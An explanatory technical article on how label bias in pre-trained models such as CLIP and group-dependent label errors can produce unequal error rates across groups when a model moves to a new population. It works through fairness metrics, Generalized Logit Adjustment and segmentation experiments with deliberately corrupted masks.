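# Label Bias in Pre-trained Models and Fairness Failures under Distribution Shift

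## Pre-training, label bias and distribution shift explained

Labels are the answers attached to training examples, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". A pre-trained model has label bias when it has learned a systematic distortion from the labels in its original training data, before anyone adapts it to a particular task. A fairness failure under distribution shift occurs when a model's error rates are similar across groups of people in one population but unequal in another. Researchers have mostly studied the two problems separately, but both can affect the same system.

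Suppose a hospital's data team wants software that flags chest X-rays with signs of disease. The team cannot collect millions of images, so it downloads a model that another organisation trained on a large image collection and trains it further on a few thousand of the hospital's own X-rays. Before release, the team checks what share of sick patients the model misses and finds it similar for men and women. A second hospital then installs the model. Its patients are older, its scanners come from another manufacturer, and its radiologists record borderline findings differently. There the model misses sick women far more often than sick men. The cause may be the labels in the original image collection, which nobody at either hospital has seen, or the first hospital's own labels. It may also be the differences between the two hospitals, which could produce the gap even if every label were correct.

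Reuse of this kind is now routine. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, the largest public platform for sharing models, hosted more than 2.6 million public model repositories on 28 February 2026. Many of these models are derived from others. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced the descent of 1.86 million models and found, for example, 146 derivatives of one IBM language model in a family tree five generations deep. It also found that documentation tends to get shorter from parent to descendant. In an analysis of 159,000 Hugging Face models cited in *When Models Meet Users* (2026), only 14% disclosed their training datasets and 18% reported any information about bias. A team that downloads a model usually cannot inspect the labels it was trained on.

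### Pre-training and the ways to adapt a model

Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as exposing a model to billions or trillions of pictures, texts or sounds, from which the model gradually forms abstract features of the data. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. Everything in this first stage is called "upstream", while the later task and its data are called "downstream". Different developers sometimes carry out the different stages.

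Upstream labels take several forms. For older image collections such as ImageNet, people assigned each picture to a category. CLIP, an image-and-text model that OpenAI released in 2021, learned from the captions of pictures on the web. A language model learns to predict the next word, so its labels are the words of the text itself. Careless annotators can therefore distort upstream labels, but so can an uneven mix of the things people photograph and write about.

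CLIP is a convenient model for explaining the routes of adaptation, because one formula covers most of them. The model turns an image x into a list of numbers v, its features, and turns a short text for each class k, such as "a photo of a dog", into another list wₖ. The probability it assigns to class k is

P(k | x) = exp(v·wₖ) / Σⱼ exp(v·wⱼ),

so the class whose text best matches the image gets the highest probability. Anyone can use the model this way without any training on examples of the task, which makes it a zero-shot predictor. The other routes, which Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Logit Adjustment*, set out side by side, differ in what they change:

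- End-to-end fine-tuning updates all the weights, so both v and wₖ can move.
- Fixed-feature transfer, also known as linear probing, freezes the part of the model that produces v and retrains only the last layer, here the wₖ.
- Prompt tuning freezes the whole model and learns a better text input from task examples.

Many people use a large language model by prompting it, which means writing an instruction, perhaps with a few worked examples, without changing the model's weights. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) points out that earlier research on whether biases persist looked mostly at fine-tuning, so those findings may not hold for a model that users only prompt.

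Fixed-feature transfer and end-to-end fine-tuning can differ in their effect on bias because they keep different amounts of the upstream model. In fixed-feature transfer, the task data can only reweight features learned in pre-training. If those features blur a distinction that matters for one group, no choice of last layer will restore it. End-to-end fine-tuning could in principle correct those features, but whether it does so with a realistic amount of data is an empirical question.

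### Two meanings of "label bias"

Researchers use "label bias" for two different things, and the remedy for one does nothing for the other.

One form of label bias is group-dependent label error, where recorded labels are wrong more often, or in a different direction, for one group than for another. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, contrast it with label noise, meaning generic disagreement between the recorded label and the intended one. Random errors that affect everyone equally are noise, but errors become bias when their frequency or direction depends on the group or on the annotation process. Direction matters as much as frequency. If annotators outline tumours too generously in one group and too tightly in another, a model can learn opposite mistakes for the two groups even when both have the same number of mislabelled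 pixels.

*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) gives a medical example. A hospital system uses a language model to generate disease labels from radiologists' reports. The reports are in different languages, some of which the model reads less well. Patients whose reports are in those languages get less accurate labels, even though no person assigned the labels.

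*Label Bias, Label Shift* (Brown and Dai, 2020) gives a simple mathematical model of label bias. In the disadvantaged group, a truly positive person is recorded as negative with probability ρ. If a share ζ of that group is truly positive, only ζ(1 − ρ) is recorded as positive. With ζ = 0.40 and ρ = 0.25, the recorded share is 30% instead of 40%. The model also allows the opposite error in the advantaged group, where some truly negative people are recorded as positive.

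The other meaning is class skew, a model's tendency to favour classes that were frequent in its pre-training data. It can arise even when every label is right. Web images contain far more dogs than kinkajous, so a model trained on them will tend to predict "dog" when a picture of a small furry animal is unclear. Zhu and colleagues use "label bias" in this sense, and they estimate the skew from downstream labelled data and the model's own predictions because the pre-training data are usually unavailable. Class skew is defined without reference to groups of people, and it becomes a fairness problem only if the rare classes matter more to some people than to others, as when a skin disease that is scarce in the pre-training images is common in one community.

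Stereotyped associations differ from both. A language model may link "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men because its training text does, even if no label is wrong and no class is rare. Image data have less obvious counterparts. *From Global to Local* (2025), a study of CLIP, cites a finding that gender in visual datasets correlates with the average colour of the image and the pose of the person. Much of the research on such associations is described as research on "bias transfer", the persistence of an upstream bias in the adapted model. The term can cover any upstream bias, so it helps to check which one a given experiment measured. A finding that gender stereotypes fade during fine-tuning, for example, is not direct evidence about whether the effects of wrong diagnoses in the upstream labels also fade.

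### Measuring fairness between groups

All the common fairness measures start from a count of right and wrong predictions. Take 100 people from one group, of whom 40 are truly positive. The model accepts 44 of them, meaning that it predicts "positive":

| | Model accepts | Model rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Truly negative | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 44 | 56 | 100 |

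The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of the group that is truly positive, 40/100 = 0.40. The true positive rate is the share of positive people the model accepts, 32/40 = 0.80, and the false negative rate is the share it rejects, 8/40 = 0.20. The false positive rate is the share of negative people the model accepts, 12/60 = 0.20. The acceptance rate is the share of the whole group the model accepts, 44/100 = 0.44. The positive predictive value is the share of accepted people who are truly positive, 32/44 ≈ 0.73.

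Whether a false positive or a false negative harms the person being classified depends on the task. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, warns that this often causes confusion. In hiring, a false negative denies someone a job. In predicting loan default, "positive" usually means the bad outcome, so a false positive denies a loan to someone who would have repaid it.

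Demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates across groups, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b), where Ŷ is the prediction and A the group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalized odds, which requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates. The difference between groups on any of these measures is a fairness gap.

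The measures can conflict when groups have different base rates. Suppose a second group also has 100 people, but only 20 are truly positive. If the model's error rates are the same as before, it accepts 16 of the 20 positives and 16 of the 80 negatives. Equalized odds holds, but the acceptance rate is 0.32 against 0.44 in the first group, which violates demographic parity, and the positive predictive value falls from 0.73 to 0.50. To equalise acceptance, the model would have to accept 12 more people in the second group. Only four positives remain, so at least eight of the 12 would be negatives, and the false positive rate would rise to at least 0.30. The difference in base rates alone produces this conflict, so a change in base rates can open or close a demographic parity gap even when the model is unchanged.

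Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity because a perfect predictor, which would accept 40 people in the first group and 20 in the second, would fail the test. They also object that it permits a firm to choose carefully in one group and carelessly in another, so long as the acceptance rates match. Critics of equalized odds point out that when base rates differ, the most accurate predictor generally has unequal error rates, so forcing them to be equal makes the model worse for some group than it could be. *Classification* replies that error rates show who is harmed by the mistakes. Label bias poses a harder problem, because equalized odds depends on knowing who is truly positive. Auditors usually have only the recorded label, and if that label is wrong more often for one group, the measured gap in error rates is wrong too.

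Small samples also make these rates imprecise. The true positive rate of 0.80 above is based on 40 people, so its standard error is about 0.06. Two groups of that size could easily differ by ten percentage points by chance. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that auditors who compare a single number with a fixed threshold will raise false alarms in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones, and recommends choosing the statistical test according to group size.

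### Kinds of distribution shift

The population on which a team develops a model is the source, and the population on which others use it is the target. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, describe the difference between them in terms of the features X (here, the image), the group A and the label Y. Each kind of shift changes a different part of the data:

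| Kind of shift | What differs between source and target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic | How common each group A is | The second hospital has older patients |
| Covariate | What X looks like, given its causes | Another camera or scanner |
| Label | How often each label Y occurs, given its causes | A disease is more common, or doctors record it differently |
| Compound | More than one of these | A new device changes both the images and the people who get scanned |

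The phrase "given its causes" matters because the patient's age and sex affect the image, as the disease does. An older population therefore produces different images overall, even if the scanner is identical. Schrouff and colleagues count a covariate shift only if patients of the same age and sex, with the same disease, yield different images. Other papers use "covariate shift" more narrowly, for cases where only the distribution of X changes.

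The label row combines a change in how common the condition is with a change in how people record it, and the two call for opposite responses. Suppose again that 40 of 100 women have a disease, but the dataset shows a positive share of 30%. Doctors may have missed ten of the 40, the dataset may describe a different year in which only 30 women were ill, or some of the sick women may never have entered the dataset. If 14 of the 40 are absent, 26 of the remaining 86 are positive, which is also about 30%. For that reason, *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* (Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn, 2023) simulates under-representation separately from label error.

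If diagnoses were missed, a model trained on these labels learns to call some sick women healthy. If only 30 women were ill, the labels are correct, and raising the positive share back to 40% would introduce errors. The share of positive labels is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires re-examining a sample of patients or finding a diagnosis from an independent source. Brown and Dai therefore use "label shift" only for a change in how often the true label occurs, and treat a change in the rate of mislabelling as a change in the relation between X and Y.

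Jones and Glocker go further and treat unfairness in general as a distribution shift problem. The source is the biased training data, and the target is a population, possibly hypothetical, with no unfair influences on the data. The fairest model is the one that performs best on the target. On this view, a model can score perfectly on held-out source data and still be biased, because the held-out labels have the same faults as the training labels. The drawback is that someone must decide which influences are unfair, which can't be determined from the data.

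### The chain from upstream labels to unequal errors

The hospital's failure could have started with biased pre-training labels. This would require three steps, each of which can fail on its own: the labels must produce a biased model, the bias must survive adaptation, and it must still affect predictions in the new population enough to cause unequal errors.

Whether wrong labels bias a model depends largely on how clearly the inputs reveal a person's group. If an X-ray shows a patient's sex, a model can learn one rule for men and another for women, and errors in the women's labels will distort the women's rule. If the image hardly reveals the group, the model has to apply much the same rule to everyone, and correct labels from one group reduce the effect of errors in the other's. Jones and Glocker mislabelled a quarter of the positive cases in one group across several medical datasets and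 found no statistically significant loss of accuracy where the group was harder to read from the image.

To test whether a bias in a pre-trained model carries over to the adapted model, researchers must take two pre-trained models that differ in that bias and adapt both with the same downstream data. With only one model, a bias that appears after fine-tuning could have come entirely from the downstream labels. These experiments are expensive for large models, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, still describes the source and impact of these biases as poorly understood.

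Testing whether fairness carries over to a new population requires a different design, in which researchers measure the fairness gap of one finished model in two populations. Schrouff and colleagues, for example, develop a model on source data and test it unchanged on target data. This design can show that fairness fails to carry over, and further tests can show which parts of the data shifted, but the design does not show whether pre-training contributed. To test that, researchers would also have to vary the upstream labels, adapt both versions of the model, and test them in the new population. Few experiments do all of this. Most of the evidence concerns either how adaptation changes an upstream bias or how a finished model behaves in a new population, and neither kind of result can substitute for the other.

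## CLIP: skewed class frequencies in the pre-training data

*CLIPure* (2025) recounts that OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images from the web. Each training step raises the similarity between an image's features and those of its own caption, and lowers the image's similarity to the other captions in the batch. In zero-shot use, phrases such as "a photo of a dog" replace the captions, with one phrase for each candidate class. For steadier results, users can average the text features of up to 80 differently worded phrases per class.

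In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) searched the captions of several web datasets for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They found that class frequencies were extremely uneven and that mostly the same classes were common or rare in each dataset. In YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned pictures, 29 classes appear fewer than ten times. Two dog breeds, the kuvasz and the Dandie Dinmont terrier, do not appear at all.

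Such frequencies influence a classifier through Bayes' rule. The probability of class y given image x is

P(y | x) ∝ P(x | y) · P(y),

where P(x | y) measures how typical the image is of the class and P(y) is the frequency of the class. A model that fits its pre-training data well learns the two factors together, so frequent classes start with an advantage. In data with the same frequencies this advantage makes predictions more accurate. In a task where the classes are equally common, it is class skew.

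### Accuracy on common and rare classes

In a 2023 study, Zhu and colleagues sorted the ImageNet classes by their estimated frequency in CLIP's pre-training data and split them into thirds. Zero-shot CLIP classified 78.0% of images correctly in the most common third and 57.2% in the rarest. The table gives their accuracy figures, in per cent, for the same version of CLIP (ViT-B/16) before and after adaptation. WiSE-FT averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, and Generalized Logit Adjustment is Zhu and colleagues' correction.

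| Classes | Zero-shot | End-to-end fine-tuning | WiSE-FT | Generalized Logit Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest third | 78.0 | 83.6 | 85.3 | 85.2 |
| Middle third | 69.8 | 83.0 | 83.7 | 84.3 |
| Rarest third | 57.2 | 77.3 | 76.4 | 78.8 |
| All classes | 68.3 | 81.3 | 81.7 | 82.8 |

Fine-tuning on ImageNet, where the classes are roughly balanced, reduced the accuracy gap between the most common and rarest thirds of classes from 20.8 points to 6.3. WiSE-FT, which mixes the original model back in, raised overall accuracy but lowered accuracy on the rarest third, as would be expected if the mixing also restores some of the original model's skew.

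Class frequency probably does not explain all of the 20.8 points. The frequencies are estimated from CLIP's own predictions, so a class whose images CLIP often misclassifies will tend to get a low estimate. Part of the link between low accuracy and low estimated frequency therefore comes from the estimation method.

Wen and colleagues used counted class frequencies instead, and found that they correlated only weakly with CLIP's accuracy on each class. The correlation was stronger in classifiers trained on class labels, and it weakened in CLIP as the pre-training data grew. A CLIP model trained on YFCC-15M reached at least 50% accuracy on 12 of the 29 classes with fewer than ten examples in that dataset.

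They attribute CLIP's weaker tilt towards common classes to its training batches. In one of their experiments, a batch of 1,024 captions contained only about 600 of the 1,000 classes, so a rare class competed with only some of the common ones at each step. To test this explanation, they trained an ordinary classifier with a random subset of the classes at each step, and its tilt fell to about that of a comparable CLIP model. This is better evidence of a cause than the correlations are, because they changed the training procedure directly.

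Rare classes still did worse on average, and frequency mattered more for bird species, flowers and satellite images. Wen and colleagues suspect that part of the remaining unevenness comes from ImageNet itself, which has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses". *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) gives frequency a larger role, arguing that how often a concept occurs in pre-training determines how well a model handles it. Its test set covers 290 of the rarest of 4,029 concepts in LAION-400M, a public dataset of 400 million captioned images. ImageNet mostly contains common objects, so the two studies may differ partly because they cover different frequency ranges.

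### How choosing the likeliest class amplifies skew

Even a mild skew can have a large effect when a model must output a single class. Suppose a model has learned odds of 60:40 between two classes from its pre-training data, and an image is too blurred to show which of the two it belongs to. The model then predicts probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If it outputs the more probable class, it assigns every such image to the first class, so a 60% share in pre-training becomes a 100% share of the predictions. If the new task has 500 such images of each class, the model gets all 500 of the first class right and all 500 of the second wrong.

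The rule is sensible when the learned odds match the population. With a true 60:40 mixture, always choosing the first class is right 60% of the time, whereas guessing at random in proportion to the odds is right only 52% of the time. The rule causes harm when the model keeps the old odds in a new population. The harm extends to images that carry some information, because the model still chooses the first class if the evidence favours the second by less than 1.5 to 1.

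Systems that learn from their own predictions can make the skew worse. In *Bridging CLIP with DINO*, Kim, Hwang and Cho (2026) studied CLIP on images degraded by effects such as noise and blur. A standard way to adapt a model without labels is to train it to be more certain of its existing predictions. On degraded images, this reinforced confident mistakes and concentrated predictions on a few classes, and average accuracy on a degraded version of ImageNet was 25.2%. The initial errors came from the poor images, so skewed predictions alone do not prove that the pre-training data was skewed. The same caution applies when using a zero-shot predictor to check whether recorded labels are right.

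### Generalized Logit Adjustment

Zhu and colleagues propose to remove the learned class frequencies from the model's scores. A score, or logit, is the logarithm of a predicted probability, up to a constant that is the same for all classes. Let P_p(y), P_s(y) and P_t(y) be the frequency of class y in the pre-training data, the downstream training data and the target population. If images of a given class look alike in all three, so that P(x | y) does not change, Bayes' rule gives

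P_t(y | x) ∝ P_p(y | x) · P_t(y) / P_p(y).

When the target classes are equally common, P_t(y) is constant and drops out. Correcting the zero-shot predictor then means dividing each class's probability by its pre-training frequency, or equivalently, subtracting log P_p(y) from the class's score.

The full method combines the zero-shot predictor, with scores f_zs, and a fine-tuned model, with scores f_ft. It assumes that the two sets of scores are independent once the true class is known. The probability of seeing both, given the class, is then the product of their separate probabilities, and applying Bayes' rule to each yields

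P_t(y | f_ft, f_zs) ∝ [P_s(y | f_ft) / P_s(y)] · [P_p(y | f_zs) / P_p(y)] · P_t(y).

Taking logarithms, with equally common target classes, gives Generalized Logit Adjustment:

f_GLA = f_ft + f_zs − log P_s(y) − log P_p(y).

For an unbalanced target, the user adds log P_t(y). If these assumptions hold and the outputs are accurate probabilities, no other way of combining the two models' scores has a lower error rate.

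Anyone with the downstream labels can count P_s(y). The pre-training frequencies, written q for short, need an estimate. Averaged over its own training distribution, a model with accurate probabilities predicts each class as often as that class occurs. Sorting the pre-training images by their true class j turns this into

q(i) = Σⱼ P_ij · q(j), or q = Pq in matrix form,

where P_ij is the average probability the zero-shot predictor gives to class i on images that truly belong to class j. The pre-training images are out of reach, but if images of class j look the same downstream, labelled downstream images can supply P_ij. To solve the equation, a computer starts with equal frequencies and multiplies by P until the answer stops changing.

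Take two classes. On images of the first, CLIP gives average probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and on images of the second, 0.3 and 0.7. These pairs are the columns of P:

| | Images of class 1 | Images of class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of class 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Average probability of class 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The first row requires q(1) = 0.9 q(1) + 0.3 (1 − q(1)), so q = (0.75, 0.25). Suppose CLIP's prediction for a new image is (0.6, 0.4). Dividing by q gives 0.8 and 1.6, which rescale to about (0.33, 0.67), so the predicted class changes from the first to the second. If a fine-tuned model trained on equal numbers of both classes also predicts (0.6, 0.4), the corrected combination is about (0.43, 0.57). Without the correction, it would be about (0.69, 0.31), favouring the first class.

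Averaging CLIP's predictions over a balanced downstream dataset would be simpler, but it understates the skew. In the example it gives (0.6, 0.4), because the average reflects the balance of the new data as well as the imbalance of the old. Zhu and colleagues checked this with small models whose training frequencies they knew. They took pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and varied the first class's share of the training data from 0.1 to 0.9. Solving q = Pq on the test images gave estimates close to the true share, while the simple average was far off. They also tried searching for the q that gives the corrected predictor the fewest errors on labelled data. This worked about as well with plentiful data, but less well with only a few labelled images per class.

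### When images of a class look different downstream

The assumption that images within a class look alike upstream and downstream lets a few labelled photographs stand in for 400 million unseen ones. Zhu and colleagues describe how this assumption can fail when the pre-training data contain as many dogs as cats overall, but more sketches of dogs than of cats. Correcting for the overall frequencies would change nothing, yet a model trained on these data will favour "dog" when classifying a sketch.

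They tested the idea with eight animal classes and a CLIP model trained on public data. A correction based on a sample of the whole pre-training set lowered accuracy on sketches from 92.25% to 89.50%, while one estimated from sketches raised it to 93.00%. With 50 sketches per class, the loss is 11 images and the gain is three, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the first correction can hurt than that the second one helps. The experiment also changes the meaning of q, because the method estimates the skew that affects one kind of image, which need not match the class frequencies in the pre-training data as a whole.

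The independence assumption is also doubtful, since the fine-tuned model starts from the zero-shot predictor's weights. If both models rely on the same clue, adding their scores counts it twice. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the two models make different predictions, and equal weights worked best in their own tests. In *Learning What the True Labels Would Teach*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) train their second classifier on CLIP's own predictions, so independence clearly fails. They choose the weights by cross-validation instead of weighting the models equally.

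### Reported gains

In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the correction helped consistently, though often modestly. On ImageNet, it raised the accuracy of end-to-end fine-tuning from 81.3% to 82.8%. WiSE-FT, which also combines both models but does not correct the skew, reached 81.7%, so combining two models does not by itself explain most of the improvement. The gains were larger with small labelled datasets. Across 11 datasets, the full method beat CoOp, a standard form of prompt tuning, by an average of 1.9 to 4.4 points, depending on the number of labelled images.

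Correcting the zero-shot predictor alone, with 16 labelled images per class, raised average accuracy on the same 11 datasets from 59.1% to 62.0%, with gains on every dataset. Class frequencies estimated with one version of CLIP also improved the accuracy of two larger versions by about one percentage point each. This is consistent with a common cause in their shared pre-training data, but the three versions also receive the same class names, which could also contribute.

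### What a correction to the scores misses

In *Rethinking the Bias of Foundation Model under Long-tailed Distribution*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied long-tailed datasets, in which a few classes have many training examples and most have few. A model adapted to such a dataset faces two imbalances. One is in the downstream labels, and ordinary logit adjustment, which subtracts log P_s(y), largely removes it. The other, which they call parameter imbalance, is already in the pre-trained weights. They argue that this is the deeper problem and that subtracting a number from each class's score does not fix it.

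In experiments by Chen and colleagues, applying Generalized Logit Adjustment after training helped only slightly. It reached 77.4% on a long-tailed version of ImageNet, against 77.1% for a fine-tuned model corrected only for the downstream imbalance. On Places365-LT, a similar dataset of scenes, the figures were 52.0% and 51.6%. When they built the pre-training correction into the training objective instead, the benefit disappeared, and the result was about the same as with ordinary logit adjustment.

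They then bypassed the last layer and classified each image by the labels of the images with the most similar features. Accuracy on the long-tailed ImageNet was between 71.2% and 71.4% whether training used no correction, the ordinary correction or both corrections, so the corrections had barely changed the features. Classes that were rare both upstream and downstream had the lowest accuracy.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a model may learn only part of what identifies a rare class. In one example, a model trained on one web dataset responds mainly to a dog's head, while a model trained on another responds mainly to its body. If the dog's head is hidden, raising the first model's score for "dog" on every image cannot supply the missing features. To address this, they fine-tune three models with different pre-training data (CLIP, OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP) and combine their predictions. The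 combined predictions reached 79.6% accuracy on the long-tailed ImageNet. On the classes with the fewest examples, accuracy was 75.0%, compared with 72.6% for the best single model.

The argument is plausible, but these results are not enough to establish it. Combining separately trained models usually raises accuracy whatever their flaws, so the gain does not show that missing features were the cause. The training-time version may instead have failed because fitting the downstream data had already removed some of the upstream skew, so that correcting for the full skew overshot. Chen and colleagues also froze the original weights and trained small added modules, which they acknowledge preserves the parameter imbalance. End-to-end fine-tuning might change the features more.

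### Later tests and the role of class names

*Domain Recentering and Confidence-Weighted Prior Calibration for Vision-Language Models* (Seol, Shin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the skew by averaging CLIP's predictions over unlabelled images, with more weight on confident predictions. It then subtracts the logarithm of this average from CLIP's scores. This alone raised average zero-shot accuracy on ten datasets from 64.6% to 68.4%, and adding a correction to the image features raised it to 68.7%. These results do not test Chen and colleagues' claim about models fine-tuned on long-tailed data. The method can also remove more than the pre-training skew, because it lowers the scores of classes that really are common in the new images.

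*Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning with Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (Han, Ye and colleagues, 2026) treats the pre-training classes as equally frequent, the opposite of Zhu and colleagues' assumption, and estimates the target frequencies from unlabelled images as they arrive. It also reports better accuracy, on 14 datasets. In its equations, the unlabelled images provide information only about the ratio of target to pre-training frequency, so a correction can improve predictions even if it attributes the mismatch to the wrong set of frequencies.

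Tang and colleagues instead attribute the offset that Generalized Logit Adjustment removes to "name bias", CLIP's tendency to give too little probability to classes with unhelpful names, such as an aircraft variant listed without its manufacturer. Name bias cannot be distinguished from a real class imbalance in the new images from the scores alone. Their method therefore starts from equal class frequencies and groups the images by visual similarity. It keeps the unevenness in CLIP's predictions if the group sizes reproduce it, and removes it otherwise.

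A class can be common on the web under one name and rare under another, so the effect of its name is hard to separate from the effect of its frequency. *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that replacing each class name with its most frequent synonym raises zero-shot accuracy on the same images, without any change to the model. Where accuracy improves, the model had already learned to recognise the class but did worse when given the rarer name.

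### From classes to groups of people

The CLIP experiments measured accuracy on classes, not on demographic groups. (Social stereotypes in CLIP, which Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Bias in Foundation Models*, also try to reduce by adjusting scores, are a separate matter.)

Class skew can still lead to an accuracy gap between groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model distinguishes two skin conditions. It correctly identifies 90% of cases of the first, which was common in its pre-training data, and 70% of cases of the second, which was rare. In one group of patients, 80% have the first condition and the rest have the second, so the model is right for 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 86% of them. In another group, only 30% have the first condition, and the model is right for 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 76%. Equalized odds holds because patients with the same condition face the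 same error rate in both groups, yet the overall misdiagnosis rate is ten percentage points higher in the second group.

If a correction made the model recognize both conditions 80% of the time, accuracy would be 80% in each group and the gap would close. The second group would gain four points and the first would lose six. With groups of equal size, overall accuracy would fall from 81% to 80%, so a team that judged the correction by overall accuracy alone would reject it.

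## Labels that are wrong for one group, and a pre-trained model used to filter them

Group-dependent label error can mislead auditors as well as models, since auditors usually have only the recorded labels. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 people, of whom 50 are truly positive. Group A's records are correct, but 20 of the positive people in group B have a record of "negative". Group B therefore has 30 recorded positives and 70 recorded negatives. An auditor compares a model that always predicts the truth with one that always reproduces the record:

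| | Accurate model | Copying model |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, apparent false positive rate | 0% | 0% |
| Group B, apparent false positive rate | 20/70 = 28.6% | 0% |
| Group B, apparent false negative rate | 0% | 0% |
| Group B, true false negative rate | 0% | 20/50 = 40% |

The accurate model fails the audit, while the copying model passes despite missing 40% of group B's positives. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) gives a similar example and calls the result "wrongly perceived fairness". A larger test set would not help, since it would contain the same labeling errors.

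Demographic parity doesn't use the labels, so it does show a gap between the groups, with the copying model accepting 50% of group A and 30% of group B. But this gap is evidence of a fault only if the groups have the same true base rate.

### How far wrong labels widen the gap

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative and tested the resulting models on data to which they had added no errors. They also measured how well a classifier could work out a person's group from the other inputs, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The last three columns show the gap in true positive rates for three of their eight comparisons:

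| Task and groups | Group readable from inputs | No labels changed | 20% changed | All changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, men and women (Adult) | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Chest X-rays, men and women (NIH) | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Employment, by ethnicity (Folktables) | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The gap between groups grew most in the datasets whose inputs made group membership easy to predict. The gap was small in the employment data, but the label errors still did harm there, because the true positive rate fell in both groups. To test whether predictable group membership explained the larger gaps, Ceccon and colleagues removed the features most closely correlated with gender from the income data, one at a time. The same label errors then had less effect on the gap. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between datasets, which differ in many other ways.

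Removing every woman from the income training data produced a gap of 0.21, the same as mislabelling a fifth of the women with positive labels. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that leaving a group out can be better than including it when its labels are somewhat wrong. The evidence for this is weak. With 20% of the labels changed, leaving the group out reduced the gap in six of eight comparisons, but only one reduction was larger than its standard deviation.

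### Outlines drawn too tightly for one group

In image segmentation, a model decides which pixels belong to an object, and the label is a mask covering the object. Parikh and colleagues introduced errors into the masks of CelebAMask-HQ, a set of 30,000 face photographs. They trimmed the borders of a chosen share of the women's masks and left the men's masks unchanged. They then trained a segmentation network with a pre-trained image encoder. All the added errors were in the downstream labels, so the experiment does not test whether upstream errors survive adaptation.

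They scored each prediction by intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and reference masks divided by the total area the two cover. The table shows how far the women's score fell below the men's, in percentage points:

| Women's masks shrunk | Gap on correct masks | Gap on recorded masks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 11.4 |
| 75% | 17.0 | 10.0 |
| 100% | 21.0 | 2.6 |

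When half the women's masks were shrunk, the gap measured against the recorded masks was larger than the true gap, but when all of them were shrunk, it nearly disappeared. The network had learned to draw tight outlines for women, and the test masks were too tight in the same way. Ordinary training had produced the copying model described in the opening example.

The label errors reduced performance almost entirely on women. In a smaller run with 8,000 training images and half the women's masks shrunk, the network scored 97.0% on men and 86.4% on women. The errors also changed the features the network learned. As the share of shrunken masks rose from none to all, the distance between the average features of men and women grew from 7.5 to 19.0.

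Parikh and colleagues then used a method called confident learning to find the errors without the correct masks. They divided the images into five parts and predicted each part with a model trained on the other four. A pixel is suspect if the model predicts a different class from its label, with a probability at least as high as the average it gives that class for pixels labelled as that class. The estimated error rate for each image is the number of suspect pixels divided by the area covered by the recorded and predicted masks. Counting the suspect pixels inside and outside the recorded mask shows whether the annotator drew it too large or too small.

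The estimated rate for men stayed around 3%. For women it rose from 3.1% with no shrunken masks to 9.3% with a quarter shrunk and 15.0% with half. The method also correctly indicated that the masks were too tight. But when all the women's masks were shrunk, both signals weakened, because the five models had learned the errors and their predictions no longer differed from the faulty masks. A comparison with the correct masks still gave rates of 18.4% for women and 2.2% for men.

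On real skin-lesion images, the estimated rate was 27.2% for darker skin and 13.9% for lighter skin before the researchers altered anything. The rate may be higher for darker skin because the outlines are worse, or because lower contrast makes the lesions harder to predict.

#### Remedies for the biased masks

When half the women's masks were shrunk, standard remedies did not reduce the true gap, which was 5.5 points without correction and between 5.5 and 7.9 points with it. These remedies included penalties for unequal error rates, methods that make the groups' features more alike, and training losses designed for random label noise. It is unsurprising that the penalties failed, since they equalise error rates computed from the wrong masks.

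Parikh and colleagues' remedy lets the network learn a separate annotation style for each group by scaling and shifting its internal features. In use, the network applies the style of the group with better labels to everyone. This cut the gap from 5.5 points to 0.5 when half the masks were shrunk, and from 21.0 to 8.9 when all were. But someone must first decide which group has the better labels. An automatic version, which chooses the group with the lower loss early in training, reduced the gap only to 4.2 and 16.1 points.

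With half the women's masks shrunk, the correction reduced the true gap to 0.5 points, but the gap measured on the recorded masks rose from 11.5 to 12.0. A team without correct masks would have seen only a slight deterioration and had reason to reject the better model.

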